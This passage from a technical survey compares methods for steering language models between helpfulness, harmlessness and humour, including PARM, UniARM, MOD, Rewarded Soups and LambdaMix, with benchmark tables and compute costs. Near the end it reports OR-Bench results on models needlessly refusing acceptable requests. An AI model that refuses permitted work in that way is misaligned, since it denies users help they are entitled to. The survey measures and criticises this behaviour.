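The correction is a sum of r terms, b₁·a₁ᵀ + … + b_r·a_rᵀ, where b_i is column i of B and a_iᵀ is row i of A. Each term uses a_i to measure one feature of the layer's input and adds a multiple of b_i to the output.

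### PARM's adapter

PARM puts a small matrix with r rows and r columns between B and A, and only this matrix depends on the user's weights:

θ(α) = θ₀ + s·B·W(α)·A.

Lin and colleagues split the correction into a part that all users share and a part that follows their preferences:

B·W(α)·A = B₁·W₁·A₁ + B₂·W₂(α)·A₂.

The shared part can learn what helpful and harmless responses have in common, such as being fluent and on topic. In the other part, a linear layer turns the preference vector into the entries of W₂. Both parts have rank 4 in the experiments, so W₂ has 16 entries. With two objectives and a matrix of the size above, the adapter has 65,584 learned numbers, and the preference weights multiply only the 32 in the linear layer.

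In ordinary LoRA, feature i of the input can only affect the output through b_i. W allows every feature to affect the output through every b:

B·W·A = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij·b_i·a_jᵀ.

For r = 2, LoRA uses b₁·a₁ᵀ and b₂·a₂ᵀ, and W adds the combinations b₁·a₂ᵀ and b₂·a₁ᵀ. Lin and colleagues prove that all r² combinations are linearly independent if the columns of B and the rows of A are each linearly independent. To see why, suppose some weighted sum Σ_i Σ_j c_ij·b_i·a_jᵀ is zero. Grouping the terms gives Σ_i b_i·(Σ_j c_ij·a_jᵀ) = 0. Since the b's are independent, every bracket must be zero, and since the a's are independent too, every c_ij must be zero. Varying W can therefore move the correction in r² directions, compared with r if W is diagonal.

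For any single preference vector, the bilinear form B·W·A is no more expressive than LoRA, although Lin and colleagues conclude that it is. B·W is itself a matrix with m rows and r columns, so B·W·A is an ordinary LoRA correction of the same rank. The extra directions matter only because all users share B and A, and PARM uses a small part of the space. Splitting a rank of 8 into two parts of rank 4 leaves 4² + 4² = 32 of the 64 possible directions. With two objectives, changing the preference vector moves W₂ along a single straight line. The full matrix provides a wider choice of lines during training.

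### Training on a new preference vector at every step

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a preference vector α at random.
2. Compute the reward model's parameters θ(α).
3. For each objective, take a batch of comparisons labelled for that objective and compute the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Multiply each loss by its preference weight, add the results, and update the adapter.

Suppose the user weights α are 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, and the losses are 0.60 and 0.50. The weighted total is then 0.18 + 0.35 = 0.53. The next training step might draw weights of (0.9, 0.1), so the same adapter also has to work for a user who cares little about harmlessness. The comparisons for each objective can come from different datasets, which helps because few datasets have labels for every objective.

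Lin and colleagues note that minimising a weighted sum of the losses gives a Pareto-optimal solution. This refers to the losses, though, and a weighted sum of losses is a different target from a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose response A is one point more helpful than B but ten points less harmless, and all the labels follow these scores. Every helpfulness label favours A and every harmlessness label favours B. With equal weights, the two losses pull equally hard in opposite directions, and the total is lowest when the reward model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. The weighted reward would favour B by 4.5 points. The two targets differ because comparison labels leave out how much better a response is. (If annotators sometimes disagree, the frequency of their choices carries some information about strength, but averaging the losses still weakens it.)

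### UniARM: shared features, scaled and shifted

Xie and colleagues argue that PARM doesn't fully separate shared features from objective-specific ones, a problem they call "feature entanglement". The shared part may pick up features that belong to one objective, and the preference-dependent part may miss what is distinctive about each. In their own reward model, UniARM, the preference vector only adjusts features that the model has already extracted from the text.

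The first step computes shared features from the layer's input h, with a correction of the same form as PARM's shared part:

h′ = (θ₀ + B₁·W₁·A₁)·h.

The preference vector enters through descriptions of the objectives. For helpfulness, the description is "The response should provide useful resources and suggestions to the user." The reward model's embedding layer turns each description into a list of numbers o_i, and UniARM averages these lists in the user's proportions, o′ = α₁·o₁ + … + α_k·o_k. Two small low-rank modules then convert o′ into a scale γ and a shift η, each with one number per feature. The layer's final output is

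(1 + γ) ⊙ h′ + η,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose three shared features have values of 2, −1 and 0.5. If γ is (0.5, 0, −1) and η is (0, 0.2, 0), the output is (3, −0.8, 0). These preferences strengthen the first feature, nudge the second and switch off the third. For a fixed preference vector, developers can build the scale and shift into the layer's own weights, so generation takes no longer than with an ordinary model.

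UniARM also changes the training loss. Besides the weighted losses for the separate objectives, it adds a loss on the overall preference:

Σ_i α_i·loss_i + λ·loss_overall.

To get the overall label for a pair, reward models score both responses on every objective, and the response with the higher weighted total wins. In the example above, B wins. With λ = 0.5, the value used in the safety experiments, the best prediction for A falls from 50% to 33%, closer to what the weighted reward implies. Xie and colleagues describe this loss as a regulariser that prevents overfitting to individual objectives. It may also help because it restores some of the information about strength that the separate labels lack. However, developers need a reward model for every objective before they can train UniARM, whereas PARM can learn from labelled comparisons alone.

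### Which parts matter?

Both papers report how removing or replacing parts of their designs affected the hypervolume and mean inner product (MIP) for helpfulness and harmlessness. The base policy was always Alpaca-7B. The diagonal version of W in the first row comes from Panacea, an earlier method that conditions a policy instead of a reward model.

| Experiment | Version of the adapter | Hypervolume | MIP |
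| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | diagonal W, rank 8 | 101.81 | 1.62 |
| | preference-dependent part only, rank 8 | 104.42 | 2.38 |
| | both parts, rank 4 each (PARM) | 113.38 | 2.59 |
| Xie and colleagues | PARM, trained again | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| | scale and shift only, no overall loss | 99.52 | 2.20 |
| | shared part, scale and shift, no overall loss | 123.53 | 3.23 |
| | the same with the overall loss (UniARM) | 129.16 | 3.58 |

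Replacing the diagonal matrix with a full one hardly changed the hypervolume but raised MIP by almost half, so the extra directions seem to help mainly to match the trade-off users request. Adding the shared part then raised the hypervolume by 9 points. That version has half as many directions as the previous one, so having more directions can't be the main reason for PARM's results.

The shared part mattered even more in UniARM. Without it, scaling and shifting the frozen model's features did worse than PARM, and adding it gained 24 points. This makes sense because a language model's untuned features weren't learned for judging responses, and rescaling them can't create new ones. The overall loss contributed another 5.6 points.

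PARM scored 113.38 in one paper and 108.95 in the other, perhaps because Lin and colleagues allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens and Xie and colleagues only 512. Since two versions of the same experiment can differ by four or five points, the gain from the overall loss is less certain than the gain from the shared part.

### A single model that is also a merge

PARM is one reward model, but what it does with the preference vector is merging. The linear layer makes W₂(α) a weighted sum, α₁·M₁ + … + α_k·M_k, where M_i is the matrix for a user who cares only about objective i. Since the preference weights sum to one, the whole model can be written as

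θ(α) = α₁·θ₁ + … + α_k·θ_k, with θ_i = θ₀ + s·(B₁·W₁·A₁ + B₂·M_i·A₂).

This is the formula of Rewarded Soups, with the user's weights as the merging coefficients. In their comparison of methods, Lin and colleagues classify Rewarded Soups, but not PARM, as merging models at inference. Xie and colleagues do classify PARM this way, and they present UniARM as free of such combinations. But the same algebra applies to UniARM. Its scale and shift are linear in o′, a weighted average of the descriptions, so the parameters of each adapted layer are again a weighted average of the parameters for the single objectives.

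PARM differs from Rewarded Soups mainly in its training. Rewarded Soups trains its specialists separately, and their average works only if linear mode connectivity holds. PARM computes the averaged model at every training step and corrects its errors, so the endpoints can move to where their averages work best. The endpoints are also very similar, because they share A and B and differ in only 16 numbers per adapted matrix.

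Like weight merging, PARM and UniARM can only produce models that lie on a straight line in parameter space when there are two objectives, but the ideal models for different preferences may lie on a curve. Replacing PARM's linear layer with a small nonlinear network would remove this restriction, but the model might behave less predictably for preference vectors between those used in training.

### Policies that take the weights as an input

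Developers can also condition the policy itself on the user's preferences, which avoids running a second network during generation but requires training the large model. Rewards-in-Context, for example, writes a target score for each objective into the prompt and fine-tunes the model on responses labelled with the scores they received. Someone then has to convert a user's priorities into target scores, which requires knowing the range of each reward, and the targets may be impossible to reach together.

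In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) put the weights in the prompt. Their method, MO-ODPO, samples a set of weights, states them in a prefix such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2", and has the policy write two responses. Reward models score both responses without seeing the prefix. The response with the higher weighted total becomes the chosen one in an ordinary DPO update.

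Suppose the two responses score (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.8) for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the prefix sets the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the totals are 0.78 and 0.64, so the first response wins. If it sets them to 0.2 and 0.8, the totals are 0.42 and 0.76, so the second wins. The same pair can therefore produce opposite labels, and the policy can predict them only by using the prefix.

The other way is to condition the parameters, as PARM does. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) did this for policies before PARM existed. It samples a preference vector, combines the parameters for the different objectives in those proportions, and trains the combination on the weighted objectives. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts such mechanisms to a different input, a user's preferred level of risk sensitivity.

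Gupta and colleagues object that combining parameters anew for every request takes a lot of compute. This is true of full models, but the objection is weaker for a PARM-style adapter, because only a small matrix in each adapted layer differs between requests.

A recent method shows what training has to do for the preference vector to have any effect. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, give a frozen policy one LoRA adapter per objective and add the adapters in the user's proportions:

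θ₀ + s·(α₁·B₁·A₁ + … + α_k·B_k·A_k).

This is PARM's formula with a particular choice of W and no shared part. In LambdaMix, Karouzos and Aletras use each sampled vector during reinforcement learning both to mix the adapters that generate the responses and to weight the rewards. They then used fixed, equal weights for one or both of these purposes during training, and measured the range of average scores that a nine-billion-parameter model could reach as the adapter mixture changed.

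| What varies during training | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness | Hypervolume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter mixture and reward weights | 1.93 | 1.98 | 0.874 |
| Adapter mixture only | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.814 |
| Reward weights only | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.796 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.820 |

Users have almost no control unless both the adapter mixture and the reward weights vary during training, probably because nothing else ties an adapter to an objective. If the mixture stays at equal proportions, the two adapters always receive the same feedback, so neither specializes in helpfulness. If the reward weights stay equal, every mixture learns the same compromise. PARM and UniARM also use the preference vector in both the parameters and the loss.

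It is less clear whether prompts or parameters work better. In Karouzos and Aletras's experiments on the same model, a prompt-conditioned policy trained on the same number of responses as LambdaMix covered a range of only 0.30 for helpfulness and 0.38 for harmlessness. But Lee and colleagues found that their prompt-conditioned policy, MAESTRO, clearly outperformed Panacea, which conditions the parameters. A plausible explanation is that a prompt has no built-in link between the user's weights and the model's behaviour, so the result depends heavily on how well the model learns that link in training.

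### What happens with unfamiliar weights?

PARM and UniARM draw their training vectors from the whole range of possible preferences, so a vector such as (0.73, 0.27) will be new to the model but close to many it was trained on. The model parameters for that vector also lie between those for its neighbours. Putting the weights in a prompt, as MO-ODPO does, doesn't guarantee this. MO-ODPO rounds its training weights to one decimal place, so the model may not treat 0.73 as a value between 0.7 and 0.8.

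However, responses can change abruptly even when the parameters change smoothly. Xie and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to vandalise a classroom. When the weight on helpfulness fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the helpfulness score of the response guided by PARM rose from 3.75 to 11.13, and at 0.4 it dropped to −3.64. UniARM's scores changed more steadily but sometimes moved the wrong way, as when the helpfulness score rose from −1.79 to 1.56 while its weight fell from 0.3 to 0.2. This is a single prompt, chosen to illustrate PARM's weakness. Some jumps are probably unavoidable on individual prompts, because a tiny change in the scores can change an early word and, with it, the rest of the answer.

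A bigger problem is that training may cover some preferences badly. Gupta and colleagues varied how often MO-ODPO trained on balanced and extreme weights. For helpfulness and harmlessness, sampling mostly extreme weights produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. For summaries, sampling mostly balanced weights made the policy give nearly the same results whatever weights the user chose. Lee and colleagues similarly found that balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but narrowed the range of results for humour and helpfulness. Sampling more extreme weights restored that range.

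No fixed distribution of preference vectors suits every pair of objectives, so MAESTRO adjusts the distribution during training. In each round, the policy answers eight prompts under sampled preference vectors, and the algorithm shifts its sampling towards the vectors with the lowest weighted scores. The policy then trains on 64 prompts with vectors from the new distribution. On both pairs of objectives, this matched or beat all three fixed distributions that Lee and colleagues tried.

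A preference can score low even when more training wouldn't improve it. Suppose the best attainable results are (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). The best weighted score is 3 for either extreme preference but 2 for equal weights, so the algorithm would keep returning to equal weights even after the policy could no longer improve on them. The distance from the best attainable score would be a better guide, but nobody knows that score in advance.

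Neither PARM nor UniARM adapts its sampling, and their ablations don't vary the distribution of training vectors, so it is unknown whether reward models are as sensitive to that distribution as policies are.

### Adding a new objective

With GenARM, a developer who wants to add humour trains one more reward model and leaves the others unchanged. PARM's linear layer has one input per objective, so adding humour requires a new input, with only 16 new numbers per adapted matrix, and more training. If the developer trains only those numbers, PARM has to handle humour using features it learned for other objectives. If the developer retrains all of PARM, adding an objective is no longer a small change.

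UniARM takes each objective as a description, so a new objective needs no new parameters. But it has learned from only two or three descriptions at a time, which is too few to learn how descriptions in general relate to scores. Xie and colleagues test it only on objectives it was trained on.

The best evidence so far is for prompted policies. Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on two pairs of objectives, harmlessness with helpfulness and humour with helpfulness. They took a policy trained on one pair and changed only the prefix to name the other, so only one objective was new each time. The policy produced most of a Pareto front, with a range four to five times as wide as the base model's under the same prompts. This suggests that the policy had learned something general about following stated weights, but not that it could handle an objective unlike any in its training.

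All these methods assume that users can say what they want in numbers. In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024), users instead mark the better response in each of a few pairs. A small network takes these pairs as input and outputs multipliers for the policy's parameters, much like UniARM's scale. Users can then express a preference that no listed objective covers, as long as it resembles the preferences of the people whose choices the network was trained on.

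## Which approach gives the best results and control, and at what cost?

Nobody has run all these methods on the same models, data and reward models. Each published comparison covers a few of them, and the method that the paper introduces usually wins. The ranking of the other methods is therefore often more useful evidence.

### Combining logits or merging weights

Shi and colleagues compared Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD) with Rewarded Soups using the same three specialists, which they trained from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD had an average reward of 0.44 and Rewarded Soups 0.39, a difference that the paper's abstract reports as a 12.8% improvement.

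The percentage means little, because adding 1 to every reward would shrink it to 3.6% without changing any preference. The separate scores are more informative.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
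| Rewarded Soups, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| MOD, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The humour specialist has a higher average than either combination. Even picking a specialist at random for each prompt would average 0.41, slightly more than the merged model. The merged model also scores below the specialists' mean on harmlessness (0.31) and humour (0.60), so linear mode connectivity fails here. The comparison may be unfair to both methods because their target includes a penalty for diverging from the reference model. The table omits this penalty, and the humour specialist may have diverged further.

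Shi and colleagues tested nine other mixed weightings. Over all ten, the weighted reward averaged 0.79 for MOD and 0.73 for Rewarded Soups. MOD scored higher in seven, and Rewarded Soups scored higher in the three others, all of which put a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. At every weighting, the merged model from Rewarded Soups was more helpful than MOD but less harmless and less funny, so neither method was better on every objective.

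For every pair of objectives, MOD had a better Pareto front than Rewarded Soups. Training a separate policy for each preference vector did better than MOD on harmlessness and humour, but on Reddit summaries MOD's front was generally better than both alternatives. Separate training optimizes the weighted reward directly, so MOD can do better only if that training falls short of the optimum, as reinforcement learning often does. In a safety test with DPO specialists, a DPO-based method that trains one policy per preference vector did slightly better than MOD.

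Shi and colleagues also stopped training some specialists early, to see how well the methods combine weak models. They weighted helpfulness, complexity and verbosity equally, and averaged the scores on all five HelpSteer attributes. With the usual KL penalty, MOD scored 59.5, Rewarded Soups 57.8 and the best specialist 59.0. With three other penalties, MOD beat merging by 1.6 to 4.7 points, but in two of these the best specialist beat MOD. These tests used only 200 prompts. The evidence favours combining logits over plain merging, but a developer should check that the chosen method beats the best single specialist.

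### A shared safety test

The most useful direct comparison comes from two papers. Lin and colleagues trained models to balance helpfulness and harmlessness on 8,000 examples and evaluated them on 1,500 others, with eleven preference vectors. All the trained models started from Alpaca-7B. Rewarded Soups and MOD combined two DPO specialists, while GenARM and PARM guided the frozen Alpaca-7B. Xie and colleagues ran nearly the same test and added UniARM.

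| Method | Hypervolume, Lin and colleagues | MIP, Lin and colleagues | Hypervolume, Xie and colleagues | MIP, Xie and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 1.40 | 68.54 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 88.73 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | not tested | not tested | 129.16 | 3.58 |

The methods rank in the same order by hypervolume both times, and no method's hypervolume changed by more than 4%. MOD again beats merging, here by about 20 points. The two models that take the preference vector as an input have the best fronts and the highest mean inner product (MIP).

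GenARM has a better Pareto front than MOD but a lower MIP, so its results are good but often don't match what the user asked for. The size of this problem is unclear, because GenARM's MIP more than doubled between the two papers while its hypervolume barely changed. Its MIP was well below that of Rewarded Soups in the first test and slightly above it in the second. The second test's shorter length limit probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the other methods' MIP rose by only about 0.2. Neither paper estimates how much results vary between training runs.

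Some of GenARM's weakness may come from both papers using the user's weights directly as the coefficients of its two reward models. Xu and colleagues had needed a much larger coefficient for harmlessness. Calibrating the coefficients on held-out prompts might restore some control without new training.

PARM and UniARM, the newer methods, also had the advantage of training for two passes over the data, while the others trained for one. This doesn't affect the gap between UniARM and PARM, since both had the same settings.

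### Larger models and a third objective

Both papers then used the seven-billion-parameter reward models to guide a frozen Alpaca model with 65 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues left out ordinary MOD and Rewarded Soups, which would have required training two models of that size. They instead used the version of MOD in which small specialists steer the large model, as in proxy tuning.

The three-objective tests added humour. Lin and colleagues guided a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with 1.1-billion-parameter reward models. Xie and colleagues guided a 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 model with seven-billion-parameter reward models. The table gives hypervolume first, then MIP.

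| Method | 65B model, Lin and colleagues | 65B model, Xie and colleagues | Three objectives, Lin and colleagues | Three objectives, Xie and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOD with small specialists | 96.57 / 2.94 | not tested | 42.92 / 0.92 | not tested |
| GenARM | 114.76 / 1.81 | 111.72 / 1.99 | 44.38 / 0.93 | 97.37 / 1.07 |
| PARM | 121.73 / 3.46 | 120.85 / 3.52 | 82.12 / 1.42 | 119.16 / 1.21 |
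| UniARM | not tested | 131.81 / 3.76 | not tested | 125.62 / 1.34 |

Only hypervolumes from the same test can be compared, and *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own results.

On the 65-billion-parameter model, the ranking is the same as before, but the differences are mostly smaller. UniARM's lead over PARM in MIP falls from 30% to 7%. The quality of the guide seems to matter more than the size of the policy in this test. UniARM had a hypervolume of 129.16 when guiding the seven-billion-parameter model, higher than PARM's 120.85 when guiding the 65-billion-parameter model. However, the test measures only helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so it may miss much of what a larger model adds.

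With three objectives, PARM's hypervolume was 85% higher than GenARM's in one paper and 22% higher in the other. Extra training can't explain the larger gap, because all the methods in that test trained for one pass. The papers used different models, and Xie and colleagues also made the guidance ten times as strong, so the size of PARM's advantage depends on the setting.

Only six of the 36 preference vectors in these tests give weight to helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together. The other 30 give no weight to at least one objective, so they don't show how the methods balance all three.

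### Policies that take the preference vector as an input

None of those tests includes a preference-conditioned policy. Karouzos and Aletras ran the broadest recent comparison of such policies, testing LambdaMix, their jointly trained mixture of adapters, on four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They reimplemented the competing methods in the same group-relative reinforcement learning set-up where they could.

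For helpfulness and harmlessness on the nine-billion-parameter model, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.874, and a policy with the objective weights in its prompt came second with 0.776. For every result from another method on this model and the largest one, at least one LambdaMix result was better on both objectives. LambdaMix also beat every merging method, including TIES and DARE, on all four models. But HoE, which routes between adapters, had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B.

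A reversal is a case where raising an objective's weight by 0.1 lowers its average score, so fewer reversals mean better control. The eleven preference vectors give ten steps for each of the two objectives, or 20 steps in all. On the nine-billion-parameter model, LambdaMix had one reversal and the prompted policy had five, the fewest of the other conditioned policies. Counting reversals measures control more directly than MIP, because a general rise in the rewards doesn't affect the count. The count doesn't show how far the scores move, though, so it is best read alongside the range of scores.

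At equal weights, LambdaMix also beat specialists trained for that weighting. It scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, compared with 5.04 and 7.75 for the better type of specialist. This is surprising because, in theory, a policy trained for one preference vector should do at least as well on that vector as a policy trained for all of them. LambdaMix used fewer training responses than the five specialists together, but it may still have used more than any one of them.

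Which of the older methods is easiest to control depends on the test. *One Model for All* (2026), which introduces a conditioned policy called MOC, found Rewards-in-Context the most controllable and effective of its baselines. Karouzos and Aletras didn't include Rewards-in-Context. Among their baselines, MOC's scores responded most to the weights on the smallest model, while the prompted policy's scores responded most on the nine-billion-parameter model.

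Karouzos and Aletras's comparison omits MOD, GenARM and PARM, although it includes another method that combines the predictions of several policies. It is therefore unknown whether a conditioned policy such as LambdaMix does better than a frozen policy guided by PARM or UniARM.

### What developers have to train and run

The next table lists the costs for k objectives and the technical requirements. "Guide" means a reward model that scores every next token.

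| Method | Trained | Run for every token | Requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate policies | one policy per preference vector | one policy | access to the policy's weights |
| Rewarded Soups | k policies | one merged policy | access to weights; same architecture and starting point |
| MOD | k policies | k policies | access to logits; same tokenizer |
| GenARM | k guides | frozen policy and k guides | access to the policy's logits; same tokenizer |
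| PARM, UniARM | one guide | frozen policy and one guide | access to the policy's logits; same tokenizer |
| Preference-conditioned policy | one policy | one policy | access to the policy's weights |

An experiment by Shi and colleagues shows why Rewarded Soups needs the common starting point. They trained two T5-large models, one for relevance and one for factuality, and merging their weights did about as well as MOD. They then reversed the signs of two attention matrices in each of the last two layers of one model, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. Merging then did noticeably worse than MOD, which uses only the models' outputs.

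The most obvious drawback of running several models is the memory they need. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a seven-billion-parameter model needs about 14 GB for its weights. MOD with three specialists needs about 42 GB, while the merged model needs about 14 GB.

Low-rank adapters remove nearly all of this difference. In the three-objective test by Xie and colleagues, GenARM's three adapters had 18.87 million parameters in total, or about 38 MB. Three specialists built this way could share one copy of the base model and fit in just over 14 GB. PARM's single adapter had a third as many parameters, which saves only another 25 MB.

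Adapters don't reduce computation in the same way. Each adapter changes the model's internal states, so every specialist still has to process each token separately and keep its own cache of earlier tokens. For a model built like Llama 2 7B, this cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, so a 1,000-token conversation adds roughly 0.5 GB for each specialist.

The number of parameters run for each token is a rough measure of computation. The figures below are for three objectives and guides with seven billion parameters each.

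| Method | 7B policy (billions of parameters) | 65B policy (billions of parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One merged or conditioned policy | 7 | 65 |
| MOD | 21 | 195 |
| GenARM | 28 | 86 |
| PARM or UniARM | 14 | 72 |

GenARM requires more computation than MOD when the policy is small, because it runs the frozen policy as well as the three guides. When the policy is large, GenARM requires less than half as much computation as MOD. PARM requires 50% less computation than GenARM with the small policy, but only 16% less with the large one.

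### Measured speed

When Lin and colleagues measured inference with three objectives, generating 512 tokens took 38.96 seconds with PARM, 48.39 seconds with GenARM and 58.98 seconds with MOD using small specialists. PARM was thus 1.24 times as fast as GenARM, a much smaller gain than their claim that using one reward model instead of k makes inference k times as fast.

PARM runs one guide and GenARM runs three, but PARM takes only about a fifth less time because both also have to run the frozen policy. If the policy takes B seconds and each guide takes R, then B + 3R = 48.39 and B + R = 38.96. A guide therefore takes about 4.7 seconds and the policy about 34.2, which is nearly 90% of PARM's time. By the same estimate, PARM would be about twice as fast as GenARM with ten objectives, since GenARM would need ten guides and PARM still only one.

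Xie and colleagues report a larger gain. Generating 128 tokens took 8.69 seconds with either PARM or UniARM and 18.61 seconds with GenARM, which is 2.14 times as long. Their guides were much larger relative to the policy, at 7 billion parameters against 13 billion, so removing two of them should save more. But if time were proportional to parameter count, the ratio would be only (13 + 21)/(13 + 7) = 1.7. Treating each timing as the policy's time plus that of one or three guides also implies that each guide is slower than the policy, though it is about half the size. GenARM's time therefore probably includes some software overhead.

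MOD's delay depends on the hardware. On one processor, three specialists of equal size take about three times as long as one specialist. On three processors they can run at the same time, so the user waits little longer, but the developer pays for three processors.

### The cost of training

Shi and colleagues trained each PPO model on three GPUs for 18 hours (54 GPU hours) and each DPO model on two GPUs for three hours (6 GPU hours). Three DPO specialists would therefore take a third as many GPU hours as a single PPO policy. The two kinds of model were trained for different tasks, so these figures don't show the compute needed for equal results, but they suggest that the training algorithm can affect compute as much as the number of objectives does.

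LambdaMix needs one training run and two adapters for two objectives. The sets of specialists in Karouzos and Aletras's comparison needed five runs and five adapters, and could serve only five preference vectors. HoE needed three stages of training, one for each objective's expert and one for the router.

Guides have a clear advantage when the policy is very large, because a developer can steer a 65-billion-parameter policy by training a seven-billion-parameter guide, or just an adapter for it. But the guide has to run for every token of every response. For a model that answers a huge number of requests, training the large policy once and serving it alone could eventually take less compute.

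### Changing the weights or the objectives

| Approach | New weights for a user | New objective | Removing an objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-output reward model and ordinary policy | retrain the policy | add an output, then retrain the policy | retrain the policy |
| Rewarded Soups | average the parameters again | train one specialist | leave its specialist out |
| MOD | change the multipliers | train one specialist | stop running its specialist |
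| GenARM | change the multipliers | train one guide | stop running its guide |
| PARM, UniARM | change the input | train the shared guide further | set its weight to zero |
| Preference-conditioned policy | change the input | train the policy further | set its weight to zero |

The scores of a multi-output reward model can be reweighted instantly, but the policy then has to be retrained to reflect the new weights. Retraining is unnecessary if the system generates several responses to each prompt and uses the reward model to pick one. New weights then take effect immediately, but choosing among 16 responses requires generating all 16.

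Karmakar and colleagues similarly write that static and conditioned methods have no "runtime slots", places where a developer can add or remove an objective while the system is running. A developer can give a conditioned policy new weights at any time, but only for the objectives it was trained on.

Merging loses its memory advantage when a system serves many users with different preferences at once, because each preference vector needs its own merged model. With full seven-billion-parameter models, keeping four merged models in memory takes 56 GB. MOD needs 42 GB for its three specialists, which can serve any number of preference vectors. Developers can avoid storing a merged model for each vector by keeping the specialists as adapters and weighting their contributions during generation.

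Adding an objective is simplest when it requires no training. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes each objective in words, such as "use concise language", and runs the same model with and without that description in the prompt. Each token's reward is the log of the ratio between its two probabilities. MATO combines the prompted versions much as MOD combines specialists, and also includes a version whose prompt lists all the objectives and weights.

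MATO adjusts the user's weights as the response develops. If R_i is the reward for objective i so far, its new weight is proportional to

w_i·exp(−R_i/τ),

where τ controls how closely the new weights follow the user's. Suppose two objectives start with equal weights and have rewards of 2 and 1. With τ = 1, their weights become 0.27 and 0.73, so the objective that is behind gets more influence. This helps prevent the model from neglecting an objective, but it also means that the user's numbers are only a starting point.

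Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 questions with four preferences each. A response passed if GPT-4o gave it at least 3 out of 5 on all four. With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 43% of responses passed when the prompt didn't mention the preferences, 70% when it listed them, and 75% with MATO. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 34%, 66% and 73%. Most of the improvement came from stating the preferences in the prompt, so any trained method should have to beat a prompt that does this. MATO also takes a lot of computation to run. With four objectives, the model computes six sets of probabilities for every token: one for each objective, one for all of them together and one without any.

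Developers can remove an objective more completely when each objective has its own specialist or guide than when all objectives share one. Setting the humour weight to zero in PARM stops the user from requesting humour, but the shared parameters still reflect the humour data. This matters when a developer finds that the labels for one objective were faulty. With Rewarded Soups, MOD or GenARM, the developer can replace that objective's model and keep the others. PARM, UniARM and LambdaMix would need full retraining, and so would Bone Soup, because it trains each of its models on a mixture of all the rewards.

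## Should developers train on all objectives together or merge specialists?

Some developers want one fixed model that does well on all the objectives, and don't need to adjust the objectives' weights later. They can build it in three ways. Data mixing pools the data or rewards for all the objectives in one training run. Merging averages the model weights of specialists. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the specialists.

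Training separate specialists to merge takes about as many steps in total as training one model on the pooled data, if each specialist trains only on the data for its own objective. Published comparisons differ on which approach produces the better model.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, tested 12 existing merging methods, one of their own and three ways of mixing data. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on ten preference datasets. For merging, they combined five specialists, trained respectively for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. For data mixing, they chose the proportions by hand, selected examples with the reward model ArmoRM, or used Hummer, a measure of how much preference datasets conflict.

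The paper's merging method, RESM, builds on TSVM, which breaks each specialist's change to a layer into directions and keeps the largest ones. TSVM then adjusts the directions from different specialists so that they overlap less. RESM also gives more weight to specialists with unusually large changes in that layer, and keeps more directions in layers where most parameters barely changed.

The table shows percentage gains over the starting model. The last column repeats the experiment with Mistral-7B-Instruct.

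| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average, Llama | Average, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixing by hand | 1.51 | 2.19 | 7.85 | 3.85 | 0.18 |
| Mixing with Hummer | 2.65 | 3.93 | 23.90 | 10.16 | 1.53 |
| Plain weight averaging | 1.43 | 8.00 | 12.75 | 7.39 | 0.04 |
| TSVM | 0.87 | 5.05 | 33.08 | 13.00 | 2.45 |
| RESM | 1.41 | 8.79 | 34.72 | 14.97 | 3.36 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is superior, but most of RESM's lead on Llama comes from one test, OR-Bench. The harmlessness score averages OR-Bench, which tests whether a model wrongly refuses acceptable requests, and Salad-Bench, which tests safety. RESM raised the OR-Bench score from 26.97 to 69.27 but slightly lowered the Salad-Bench score, from 91.16 to 89.92. The merged model made far fewer needless refusals, which is valuable, but it wasn't safer. If Salad-Bench alone measured harmlessness,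 the average gains would be 2.9% for RESM, 3.3% for plain averaging and 2.5% for Hummer.

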